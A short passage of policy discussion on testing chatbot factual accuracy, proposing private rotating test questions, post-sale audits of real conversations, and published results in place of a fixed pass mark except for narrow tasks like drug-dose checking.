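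An independent laboratory could draw new questions for each round of testing and keep them private until the round ends. Publishing them afterwards would let companies challenge wrong reference answers. The regulator could also check a sample of real conversations after the product goes on sale. If the test score rose while the error rate in those conversations stayed the same, the test would need replacing.

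For general factual accuracy, requiring a common test and published results seems better than a fixed pass mark, because nobody has yet shown what score indicates that a chatbot is safe across all its uses. A pass mark is easier to defend for a narrow task such as checking drug doses, where experts can define the questions, agree on the answers and estimate the harm from a mistake.
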